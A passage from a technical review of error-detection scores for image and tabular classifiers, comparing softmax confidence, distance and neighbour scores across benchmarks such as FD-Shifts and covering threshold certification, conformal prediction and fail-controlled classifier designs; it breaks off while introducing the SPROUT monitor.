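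## What comparative benchmarks show on ordinary and shifted data

Researchers who introduce a reliability score usually also choose the data, the classifier and the competing scores. Broad benchmarks test many scores under the same conditions. In most of them, softmax confidence is hard to beat at finding ordinary errors, which is difficult to reconcile with the gains that papers on neighbours and graphs report.

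### FD-Shifts and four separate research areas

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare methods from misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification, which aims to give predictions meaningful confidence values. Each field had its own tests and baselines. Nobody had compared ConfidNet with two similar methods that also learn a confidence score.

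The benchmark uses six main image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, everyday objects (BREEDS), animals caught on wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and tissue slides from several hospitals (CAMELYON). It covers ordinary test images and three kinds of shift. Corruption adds blur, noise or similar damage, with 15 types at five strengths. New subclasses are unseen varieties of a known class, such as sharks shown to a classifier that learned "fish" from other species. Images from new classes don't match any label the classifier can choose.

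FD-Shifts counts the classifier's errors because outlier tests reward a score for accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and can also reward it for rejecting correct predictions. For example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears may correctly answer "ape" for a species that was not in its training data, and an outlier test would reward rejecting that answer. When the test includes new classes, every prediction on them is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues leave misclassified familiar images out of these tests, so that they measure only how well a score separates new classes from correct predictions.

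On small convolutional networks, the benchmark covered MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, versions of these averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (dropout), and the three learned scores. It also covered several scores on a vision transformer, including Mahalanobis distance, its only distance-based score. No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of test sets and shifts. On both kinds of network, MSP or its dropout average was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes.

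The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the vision transformer (lower is better).

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Everyday objects, new subclasses | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
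| CIFAR-100 with new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance does worse in every row where a correct answer exists, but better in two of the three rows with new classes. Values can't be compared across rows because the classifier's error rate varies.

Softmax confidence was the safest choice overall, but not the best on every dataset. Compared with softmax confidence, ConfidNet halved the AURC on ordinary tissue slides, from 10.1 to 5.0, but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs, from 62 to 143. Dropout averaging usually helped the convolutional network, but it raised the transformer's AURC from 62.5 to 304 on tissue slides from other hospitals.

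Even methods that train a network to abstain may do better with softmax confidence. One such method, Deep Gamblers, had an AURC of 89.8 on CIFAR-100 with its own abstention score and 66.3 with dropout-averaged softmax confidence. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the same remedy for other such methods.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make MSP look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, a softmax computed with ordinary 32-bit numbers can round the top probability to exactly 1, which gives many predictions the same score. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the transformer's error AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%, and 16-bit numbers lowered it to 69.3%. The convolutional network lost almost nothing at 32 bits. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax, largely avoids the problem. Without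 either fix, a new score can appear to beat MSP when a more precisely computed MSP would have matched it.

### Scores based on the geometry of features

Testing a single Mahalanobis score reveals little about distance-based scores in general. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) followed the FD-Shifts protocol to compare about 20 scores, many of them based on the geometry of the feature space. They trained a VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, for both networks.

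The researchers ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC in each test and identified the group of scores that did not differ significantly from the best. This shows which scores lead consistently but not by how much. The table lists the scores that stood out.

| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | MSP, generalized entropy | MSP, generalized entropy |
| Unfamiliar images, similar to the training data | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
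| Unfamiliar images, less similar | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide uses nearby training examples, and CTM uses the angle between a feature vector and the typical vector of a class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and kernel PCA measures how much of a feature vector is lost when it is compressed and rebuilt.

The lower two rows cover only images from other datasets, which the researchers used CLIP to group by similarity to the training data. Every prediction on these images counts as a failure, and the evaluation compares their scores only with those of correctly classified in-distribution images. The finding that geometric methods do better under strong shift therefore doesn't cover noisy photographs or scans from a new hospital, where many predictions are still correct.

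Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class can shrink towards their average, while the class averages spread out at equal angles and the weights of the final layer line up with them. The convolutional network for TinyImageNet came close to this state. The feature vectors of familiar images then point almost exactly towards a class average and those of unfamiliar images fall between the averages, so CTM and NNGuide work well. The fine-tuned transformer keeps more structure from its earlier training, and its class averages are less informative. Collapse should help less with detecting ordinary errors, because the feature vector of an image that the network mistakes for a cat may lie close to the cat average.

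The number of classes also affects the two tasks differently. With many similar classes, a network may recognise a photograph as some kind of terrier without being sure which. Low confidence is then an appropriate warning of error but a misleading sign that the image is unfamiliar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work in which the maximum logit beat MSP at detecting unfamiliar images by more than 10 AUROC points on large datasets, but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

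### Testing for errors and unfamiliar images together

A classifier in use may meet both kinds of problem. Li and colleagues, who proposed separate scores for familiarity and trustworthiness, tested the idea on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. An accepted prediction counts as a failure if the image is unfamiliar or the answer is wrong. They judge a pair of scores by its best F1, which balances the correctness of accepted predictions against the share of familiar images that the system handles correctly:

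F1 = 2 × correct predictions accepted / (all predictions accepted + all familiar images).

Suppose a test has 100 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. The system accepts 70 predictions, of which 60 are correct and four are wrong on familiar images, and six are on unfamiliar images. F1 is then 120/170, or 0.71. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the average of the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each coverage of the familiar images.

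Adding a second score can't worsen either measure, because its threshold can be set to reject nothing, so a small gain is weak evidence that the second score helps. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs, both multiplied by 1,000. The classifiers are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and the transformer DeiT-B for ImageNet.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | MSP | Neighbour distance | MSP and neighbour distance | MSP and Mahalanobis |
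|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar | 203 | 221 | 197 | 202 |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 368 | 347 | 335 | 355 |
| ImageNet, similar | 241 | 261 | 229 | 226 |
| ImageNet, very different | 98 | 103 | 79 | 77 |

MSP alone beats neighbour distance alone in three of the four rows. Adding neighbour distance to MSP lowers the figure by 3% to 5% when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, and by 9% to 19% when they are very different.

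These figures use the best thresholds for each test set. In a more realistic check, Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them with handwritten digits. Combining MSP with ReAct, a score that limits unusually large feature values, raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0. When the thresholds were chosen on the digits, F1 rose from 27.2 to 31.9, so about two-thirds of that gain depended on choosing thresholds on the test data.

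Li and colleagues recommend MSP for the trustworthiness score because their results were much worse with ViM, a score designed for unfamiliar images. The evidence for this recommendation is faulty. The system accepts an image only if both scores pass their thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores should change nothing. Yet the paper reports a DS-F1 of 67.5 for one arrangement of MSP and ViM and 47.3 for the other. The lower figure is also below the 67.4 for MSP alone, which the paper's own proof rules out. The search for thresholds may have covered only values from 0 to 1, which suit probabilities but not ViM.

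The paper also introduces SURE+, a training recipe that had a larger effect than most second scores. It trains on mixtures of images and on images blended with textures, favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the network's weights, and averages those weights during training. On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and lowered the AURC of MSP on ordinary images from 61.6 to 39.4. The best possible AURC for those accuracies falls from 27.9 to 18.0, so a little under half of the improvement comes from having fewer errors to find.

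In the joint test with similar unfamiliar images, SURE+ lowered the AURC of MSP from 202 to 173, a much larger drop than neighbour distance gave. Adding neighbour distance to the SURE+ network made no further difference in that test, but with very different images it lowered the AURC from 314 to 253. Unlike post-hoc methods, SURE+ requires retraining the classifier.

### Medical images and new hospitals

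Softmax confidence was also a strong baseline on medical images in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), which compares nine scores on six datasets. The scores include the Trust Score, ConfidNet and ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks. Ensembles made the predictions more accurate but did not consistently detect errors better once the measure controlled for accuracy. Kalita and Singh cite another medical benchmark, covering distribution shift, where no single score was best in every setting.

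Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested error detection across hospitals. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the site and network.

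The confidence score is the distance between the network's output and the decision threshold, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the network gives a finding a probability of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the log-odds are −0.41 and −1.10, so the score is 0.69. Among positive decisions, this score had an error AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. Accepting only the more confident half of these decisions still reduced the share of false positives by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, that share fell from 57% to 42%.

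The study also tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, could help detect errors. Its measure divides the share of the highlighting that falls on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies, so 90% of the highlighting on a chest that covers 60% of the image gives 1.5. Adding this measure to a confidence-based detector fitted at the NIH never improved error AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered error AUROC by 0.023.

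The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between highlighting on the chest and errors reversed. At the NIH, among decisions with similar confidence, those with more highlighting on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat such highlighting as a sign of error. In Hanoi, it was a sign of a correct decision. Part of the change probably reflects a different mix of findings. The labels also differed, since software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label. Refitting the detector with local labels improved the detection of some missed findings but not of false positives.

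The networks' own decision thresholds also transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected 0.8% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with oedema above others fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83.

Skin images are the clearest case where a neighbour score does better. In *Super-TrustScore*, Naushad and Voiculescu trained a Swin transformer to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, then tested it on images from the same source, images from a hospital in Barcelona and smartphone photographs from Brazil. Their score is the sum of two ratios that compare the predicted class with the alternatives. One extends the Trust Score by averaging the distances to the k nearest examples. The other divides the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. The table gives AURC multiplied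 by 1,000.

| Score | Same source | Barcelona | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 76.9% | 51.5% | 38.7% |
| MSP | 72.8 | 384 | 521 |
| ConfidNet | 60.5 | 357 | 542 |
| Trust Score | 61.2 | 358 | 486 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.8 | 338 | 482 |
| Super-TrustScore | 50.5 | 283 | 454 |

On images from the same source, Super-TrustScore closes half the gap between MSP's AURC and that of a perfect ranking, which is about 29. When the system accepts half of its predictions, the error rate is 1.9% with Super-TrustScore and 4.4% with MSP. No score makes the classifier usable on the Brazilian photographs, where 48% of the accepted half are still wrong with Super-TrustScore.

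Naushad and Voiculescu do not report the numerical precision of their softmax, so rounding could explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the dropout averages and ensembles, which should produce fewer exact ties, also had a higher AURC than Super-TrustScore on all three datasets.

### Detectors from software engineering

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) examined three tools from software engineering for checking a network in use. It tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and applied Prophecy to this task for the first time. SelfChecker estimates how densely each class's training examples lie around an input in several layers, and raises an alarm when most of those layers favour a class other than the predicted one. DeepInfer works backwards through the network to derive conditions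 that an input should satisfy. Prophecy learns decision trees that predict errors from the activity of the network's units.

The most dependable result is for SelfChecker on CIFAR-10, where the replication closely matched the original. The classifier made 1,955 errors in 10,000 predictions, and SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of them, or 64%. It also wrongly flagged 239 of the 8,045 correct predictions, or 3%. Analysing the training data took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory.

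The study also compares the three tools on 29 small networks for tabular data, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones. The averages were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, but the underlying error counts are inconsistent. SelfChecker's results imply 538 errors for each of the 12 networks trained on a bank's marketing data, whereas the study's description of those networks gives between 189 and 538. DeepInfer's CIFAR-10 result implies 4,401 errors instead of 1,955. The tools were apparently not judged on the same errors, so their averages do not establish which is best.

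Pinconschi and colleagues did not test a softmax score because earlier work had found softmax confidence unreliable. This omission is a serious gap, since unreliable probabilities can still rank errors well. Without that baseline, the study cannot show whether SelfChecker's alarms are worth the computation they require.

### Which families the benchmarks include

The table shows how each study covers the three families of scores. The last row is the original NeighborAgg paper, for comparison.

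| Study | Classifier's output | Comparison with training examples | Graph of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | MSP, entropy, maximum logit, ConfidNet | Mahalanobis, transformer only | None |
| *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* | MSP, dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet | Trust Score | None |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | MSP, entropies, energy, maximum logit | Mahalanobis, NNGuide, CTM | None |
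| Li and colleagues | MSP, energy, maximum logit | Mahalanobis, neighbour distance | None |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Margin, agreement between mirrored images | None | None |
| Pinconschi and colleagues | None | SelfChecker | None |
| Naushad and Voiculescu | MSP, dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet | Trust Score, Mahalanobis, Super-TrustScore | None |
| *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* | MSP, ConfidNet | Trust Score, Mahalanobis | NeighborAgg, graph convolutions |

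None of the broad benchmarks tests a learned graph of examples, so the evidence for NeighborAgg on images and tables comes from its developers, who also chose the classifiers. Graph researchers compare methods, but on data that already contain links. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, compares its method with energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, GNNSafe and GEBM, all computed from graph networks. It also describes ensembles as the standard that new methods have to beat. Yu and colleagues likewise tested error detection only on data with existing links.

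The Trust Score appears in only two of the seven other studies, perhaps partly because it requires a neighbour search. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) objects that this search takes too much computation and memory on large datasets. Faster searches have weakened this objection, and neighbour distance is now a common baseline. But unlike the Trust Score, plain neighbour distance does not use the predicted class, so its results are a poor guide to how well the Trust Score would perform.

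### Why the results conflict

The quality of the classifier's own confidence seems to matter most. In NeighborAgg's tests on letters, the Trust Score beat confidence when the classifier was logistic regression but lost to it when the classifier was a random forest. Shin and Kim found that CANARY gained more where MSP ranked errors less well. The skin-lesion classifier fits this pattern, because its classes overlap heavily and it was wrong on 23% of ordinary images. But distance doesn't help on every difficult task. The FD-Shifts transformer's worst AURC on any ordinary test set was on wildlife photographs, where MSP scored 86 and Mahalanobis distance did much worse, at 188.

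Plain Mahalanobis distance may have failed there partly because it ignores the predicted class. Naushad and Voiculescu tested this on the same skin classifier and features. On ordinary images, the distance to the nearest class had an AURC of 100.8, while the ratio that compares the predicted class with the nearest alternative had 58.3. MSP had 72.8, so changing only the formula took distance from worse than MSP to better. The choice of feature space probably matters too. Two earlier tests of the Trust Score on CIFAR-10 used different feature spaces and reached opposite conclusions, but they also trained their networks differently.

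How the number of classes affects neighbour scores is still conjecture. A rare class among 100 is more likely to lack a close example than one of seven kinds of lesion, which would favour the Trust Score on the skin data. No study here varies the number of classes while keeping the images and classifier quality fixed. Naushad and Voiculescu propose studying this question.

Extra labels help some methods more than others. NeighborAgg learns from validation labels that MSP doesn't use, though these explain only part of its gain. The choice of examples can also matter greatly. On CIFAR-10, Prophecy's correlation with actual errors rose from 0.06 to 0.50 when the researchers balanced the right and wrong predictions it learned from. Li and colleagues tuned the settings of their scores on both familiar and unfamiliar validation images, an advantage that someone facing an unforeseen kind of input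 would not have.

The same gain can also look negligible or large depending on the measure. In the joint test on ImageNet with very different unfamiliar images, adding neighbour distance to MSP raised the best F1 only from 79.05 to 79.10 but lowered AURC by 19%. The extra score barely improved results at the best single pair of thresholds, though it helped considerably at other coverages.

The kind of shift explains part of the remaining conflict. In FD-Shifts, Mahalanobis distance was usually worse than MSP when the input belonged to one of the classifier's classes and often better when it didn't. The skin images are an exception. Their classes stayed the same in Barcelona and Brazil, but Mahalanobis distance still beat MSP in both places. It was clearly worse than MSP on tissue slides from other hospitals, even though these are also medical images from new sites and both classifiers are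 transformers. The heavy overlap between kinds of lesion may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this, so a result from one kind of medical image is weak evidence about another.

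## Turning a score into a working safeguard

A reliability score only ranks predictions. To act on it, a developer has to choose a threshold and then find out how many errors will still get through.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* chooses a point on the risk-coverage curve according to how often the application needs a decision and what error rate it can accept. Assigning costs to errors and reviews makes this choice more precise. The system should accept a prediction only when its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an accepted error, the same limit as for rejecting nodes in a graph. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the limit is 10%. If reviewers are wrong in 3% of cases, their errors raise the expected cost of each review by 30%, and the limit rises to 13%.

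If the probabilities were calibrated, a 10% limit would mean an MSP threshold of 0.90. But Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 0.981 on 1,000 held-out images and was right on only 92.4% of them. Counting errors on labelled data is safer than trusting the probabilities. The table does this for the network's 10,000 test images, with the highest-MSP predictions accepted and the rest sent to review.

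| Share accepted | Accepted errors | Total cost if an error costs 5 reviews | If it costs 20 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5,040 | 5,160 | 5,800 |
| 70% | 43 | 3,215 | 3,860 | 7,300 |
| 80% | 98 | 2,490 | 3,960 | 11,800 |
| 90% | 283 | 2,415 | 6,660 | 29,300 |
| 100% | 708 | 3,540 | 14,160 | 70,800 |

The best coverage in the table is 90% if preventing an error is worth 5 reviews, 70% if it is worth 20 and 50% if it is worth 100. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% saves 1,000 reviews but lets through 185 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth less than about 5.4 reviews.

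A threshold that suits one classifier may be useless for another. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) rejected every prediction with a probability below 0.8. On a dataset of network attacks, this rejected 62% of a logistic regression's predictions but none of a decision tree's, because the tree gave every prediction a probability of 1.

### Why a good ranking promises no error rate

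Error AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the error rate among accepted predictions does. At 80% coverage, Gogulapati's system accepts 85% of the correct predictions and 14% of the wrong ones, and 1.2% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If the network were wrong on 30% of images instead of 7%, and each group's score distribution stayed the same, the error AUROC would still be 0.923, but 6.5% of the predictions accepted at the same threshold would be wrong.

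A small labelled sample can also be misleading. If 5% of accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 50 still has an 8% chance of containing no errors. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors is partly selecting for this kind of luck.

### Certifying an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a way to choose a threshold for a trained network so that the error rate stays below a target with a stated probability. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while accepting almost 60% of test images. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most likely ones.

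Certification requires calibration data, which are labelled examples not used to train the classifier or fit the score. The developer fixes the classifier, the score and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. Gogulapati uses up to 21 evenly spaced quantiles of each score, computed on a separate set of images, as the candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the developer then counts how many calibration predictions are accepted and how many of those are wrong.

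If the examples are independent draws from one population, the number of errors among m accepted predictions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, U, is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would have only a small probability δ:

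probability of k or fewer errors among m predictions, at error rate U = δ.

With no errors, this becomes (1 − U)^m = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/m). For 178 accepted predictions with no errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/178), or 1.7%.

This calculation is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. If 20 independent candidates each have a 5% chance of a bound that is too low, there is a 64% chance that at least one bound is too low. Real candidates share most of their accepted examples, so the chance is lower but hard to calculate. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, which works however they are related. Gogulapati compares five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, for a total of 315 rules, so δ becomes 0.05/315, or 0.00016. The bound for the same 178 predictions rises to 4.8%.

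*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds without this correction, so it claims no guarantee over the whole search. Instead, it checks the chosen threshold on held-out data.

The last step is to find the thresholds whose bound meets the target and keep the one that accepts the most predictions. On Gogulapati's 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 predictions, 15 of them wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8% and the corrected bound was 4.03%, which meets a target of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound, would have given 9.0% and missed the target. All 315 Clopper-Pearson bounds hold at once with at least 95% probability, so picking among them after seeing the results is safe.

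Testing fewer candidates reduces the data required. To certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 accepted predictions without an error for a single threshold, 118 for 21 candidates and 171 for 315. *When should we trust the annotation?* tests thresholds in a short sequence instead of a full grid and divides δ by the number of steps.

*LEC* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target for as long as the system uses it. If a developer will calibrate a safeguard once and run it for years, the stricter guarantee seems worth the lower coverage.

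### ShiftGuard: does feature distance help?

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard uses certification to test whether feature distance adds anything to confidence. It trains one ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and uses another 2,000 to choose the best epoch. It uses three more sets of 1,000 images each, one to compute the class averages, one to fit combined scores and one for calibration.

The distance score measures how far a feature vector lies from the average for its predicted class, after rescaling each of the 512 features by its standard deviation. Two other scores use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal and outputs a probability of error. One uses MSP and entropy, and the other also uses distance. The table gives test coverage at a 5% target for three sizes of calibration set.

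| Score | Error AUROC | Coverage, 250 images | Coverage, 500 images | Coverage, 1,000 images | Errors among accepted, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Distance | 0.8224 | Not certified | Not certified | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| All three | 0.8814 | Not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.21% |

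Adding distance made the ranking worse and reduced certified coverage. The three scores based only on softmax probabilities were practically tied. With 250 calibration images, each accepted 178 without an error, just above the minimum of 171. A single error would have raised the bound to about 6.1%, so a slightly worse ranking was enough to lose certification.

At 1,000 calibration images, the observed error rates are well below 5% because the bounds allow for chance variation across all 315 rules. Gogulapati also tested a 10% target, but that test shows little because the network's error rate on the test images was already below that, at 7.08%.

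Distance did the most harm among the most confident predictions. In the more trusted half of the test images, entropy let through 8 errors and the three-signal score let through 34. At 90% coverage, the counts were nearly equal, at 281 and 286. Gogulapati suggests that most correct predictions have almost the same MSP, so even a little noise from the distance reorders them. Logistic regression is also fitted to produce good probabilities rather than a good ranking. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet, but CANARY's results fit the second, since it tunes its weight for ranking and rarely does worse than MSP.

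Adding distance to MSP and entropy lowered AUROC by 0.035 to 0.049 (95% interval from resampling the test images), so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the loss. A different training run might still give another result, because the study used only one random seed. It also used only one network and one dataset. Despite its name, ShiftGuard includes no shifted data. Its distance score ignores correlations between features and clusters within a class, so the result is evidence against this simple distance, not against the Trust Score or nearest neighbours.

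### Where the guarantee stops

The binomial calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration data. If a hospital buys a new scanner, errors may become more common at every confidence level, and the old bound no longer applies. The change can be drastic, as it was for the skin-lesion classifier on smartphone photographs from Brazil. A developer can detect such a change by periodically checking a random sample of accepted predictions, since checking only flagged cases would miss it.

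Even without a shift, the certificate covers only the average over all accepted predictions, so the error rate for one class can exceed the target. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 images and 20 are wrong, which meets a 5% target. If 100 of the images show cats and ten of the errors are among them, the error rate for cats is 10%. Gogulapati's network recognises 97.1% of cars but only 83.7% of cats, and it most often confuses cats with dogs.

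Certifying each class separately takes much more data. ShiftGuard's 1,000 calibration images include between 83 and 118 of each class, so no class could reach the 171 error-free predictions needed for a 5% target. Separate certificates would also mean ten times as many rules, which would require a stricter correction and raise the minimum to 216 per class. Even then, a certificate for cats would not guarantee the prediction for an individual cat photograph, because it too would hold only on average.

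For problems with two classes, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives each class its own error target. The method assigns scores below a lower threshold to one class and scores above an upper threshold to the other, and makes no decision on scores in between. It accepts a pair of thresholds only if the calibration data give strong evidence that both classes meet their targets. The evidence is a likelihood ratio that compares a low error rate with the target. If the target is 5% and the low rate is 1%, each correct decision multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which cancels about 39 correct decisions.

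### Conformal prediction with Trust Scores

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single answer and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. A simple version computes one minus the probability of the true class for each calibration example. With 99 examples and a coverage target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest of these values as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.75, every class with a probability of at least 0.25 enters the set. The photograph with probabilities of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for fox gets the set "cat or dog". (Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true class, not the share of predictions accepted.)

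This guarantee is also an average. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) gives the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients. Prediction sets that always contain the correct diagnosis for those patients and always omit it for the rest reach 90% coverage, even though they fail the patients who need them most.

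On four image datasets, Kaur and colleagues found that coverage was worst where the classifier was confident but gave the true class a low rank. That rank is unknown for a new image, so they use the Trust Score as a substitute. Their method replaces the single cutoff with a smooth polynomial function of confidence and the Trust Score, fitted to the calibration data, so doubtful images can get larger prediction sets.

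The table compares this method with ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% coverage target. The coverage gap is the average distance between a group's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. Each group contains test images with similar confidence and a similar rank of the true class.

| Dataset | Coverage gap, ordinary | Coverage gap, with Trust Score | Average set size, ordinary | Average set size, with Trust Score |
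|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33.1 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, uneven classes | 19.9 | 17.1 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places (scenes) | 25.6 | 22.1 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places, uneven classes | 13.2 | 11.8 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

Coverage became more even on all four datasets, but large gaps remain. On ImageNet the new sets are five times as large, so it is hard to accept Kaur and colleagues' description of them as not significantly larger. A simpler version with a separate cutoff for each group of images had almost the same coverage gap on ImageNet, 23.8 points, with only 7.2 classes per set.

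The paper also states a coverage guarantee for every combination of a confidence band and a Trust Score band. However, the functions it uses treat the two bands separately, so they ensure coverage only within each individual band.

On a dataset of 114 skin conditions, the method did not use patients' skin types. Coverage for the worst-served skin type rose from 86% to 87%, which is within the margin of error. The average prediction set contained 30 conditions, too many to help a doctor much.

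Conformal coverage does not limit the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a classifier produces prediction sets for 100 photographs, and 90 of the sets contain the true class. The system accepts only the 50 photographs whose sets contain a single class. If all ten sets that miss the true class are among those 50, 20% of the accepted predictions are wrong despite 90% coverage. A developer who wants to limit the error rate among accepted predictions should certify the acceptance rule directly.

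### Fail-controlled classifiers

When a system rejects a prediction, it needs another way to respond. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar and colleagues treat the classifier as an unreliable part of a larger system, which rejects suspected errors so that other parts can handle them. A car can brake or ask the driver to take over, and a train can stop, but an aircraft needs a different response because it has to keep flying.

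They describe nine designs. Some check a single classifier's input, output, running time, or a combination of these. Others combine classifiers, for instance by voting or by passing a rejected case to the next classifier. Passing cases on works best if the early classifiers make few errors on the cases they answer, even if they reject many, because the later ones can classify the rejected cases.

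How well such a design works depends on the share of errors it catches and the share of correct predictions it loses. The table shows both, calculated from the published rates. In the first four rows, the test data include kinds of attack or fault that were missing from the classifier's training data.

| Classifier, check and data | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, input and output checks, network attacks | 79% | 14% |
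| Random forest, input and output checks, software errors | 78% | 5% |
| Random forest, input check, air and oil leaks | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |
| Logistic regression, output threshold of 0.8, network attacks | 93% | 52% |
| ResNet-50, plain probability, MidJourney images | 33% | 14% |
| ResNet-50, combined uncertainty, MidJourney images | 87% | 48% |

The result for leaks is nearly perfect, but almost all of the errors seem to come from one type of failure that the classifier had not seen. The input checker is also a supervised model, and the paper's main text does not specify its training examples. If they included this type of failure, the result would not carry over to a fault that nobody anticipated.

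The last two rows come from *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, which flags errors by detectors of AI-generated images. The combined score catches far more errors than plain probability, but it rejects almost half of the correct predictions. On images from Stable Diffusion, another image generator, plain probability caught 97% of errors and rejected only 1% of correct predictions. The study appears to have tuned its thresholds on those images, which would explain why the results on MidJourney are much worse.

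### SPROUT

SPROUT is a safety monitor for classifiers whose internals are hidden. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) introduced it, and *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) extended it to more kinds of classifier. SPROUT can use nine measures of uncertainty, including MSP, entropy, agreement with other classifiers, agreement among neighbours and how accurately a network called an autoencoder rebuilds the input after compressing it. A second model takes these measures as input and accepts or rejects the prediction.

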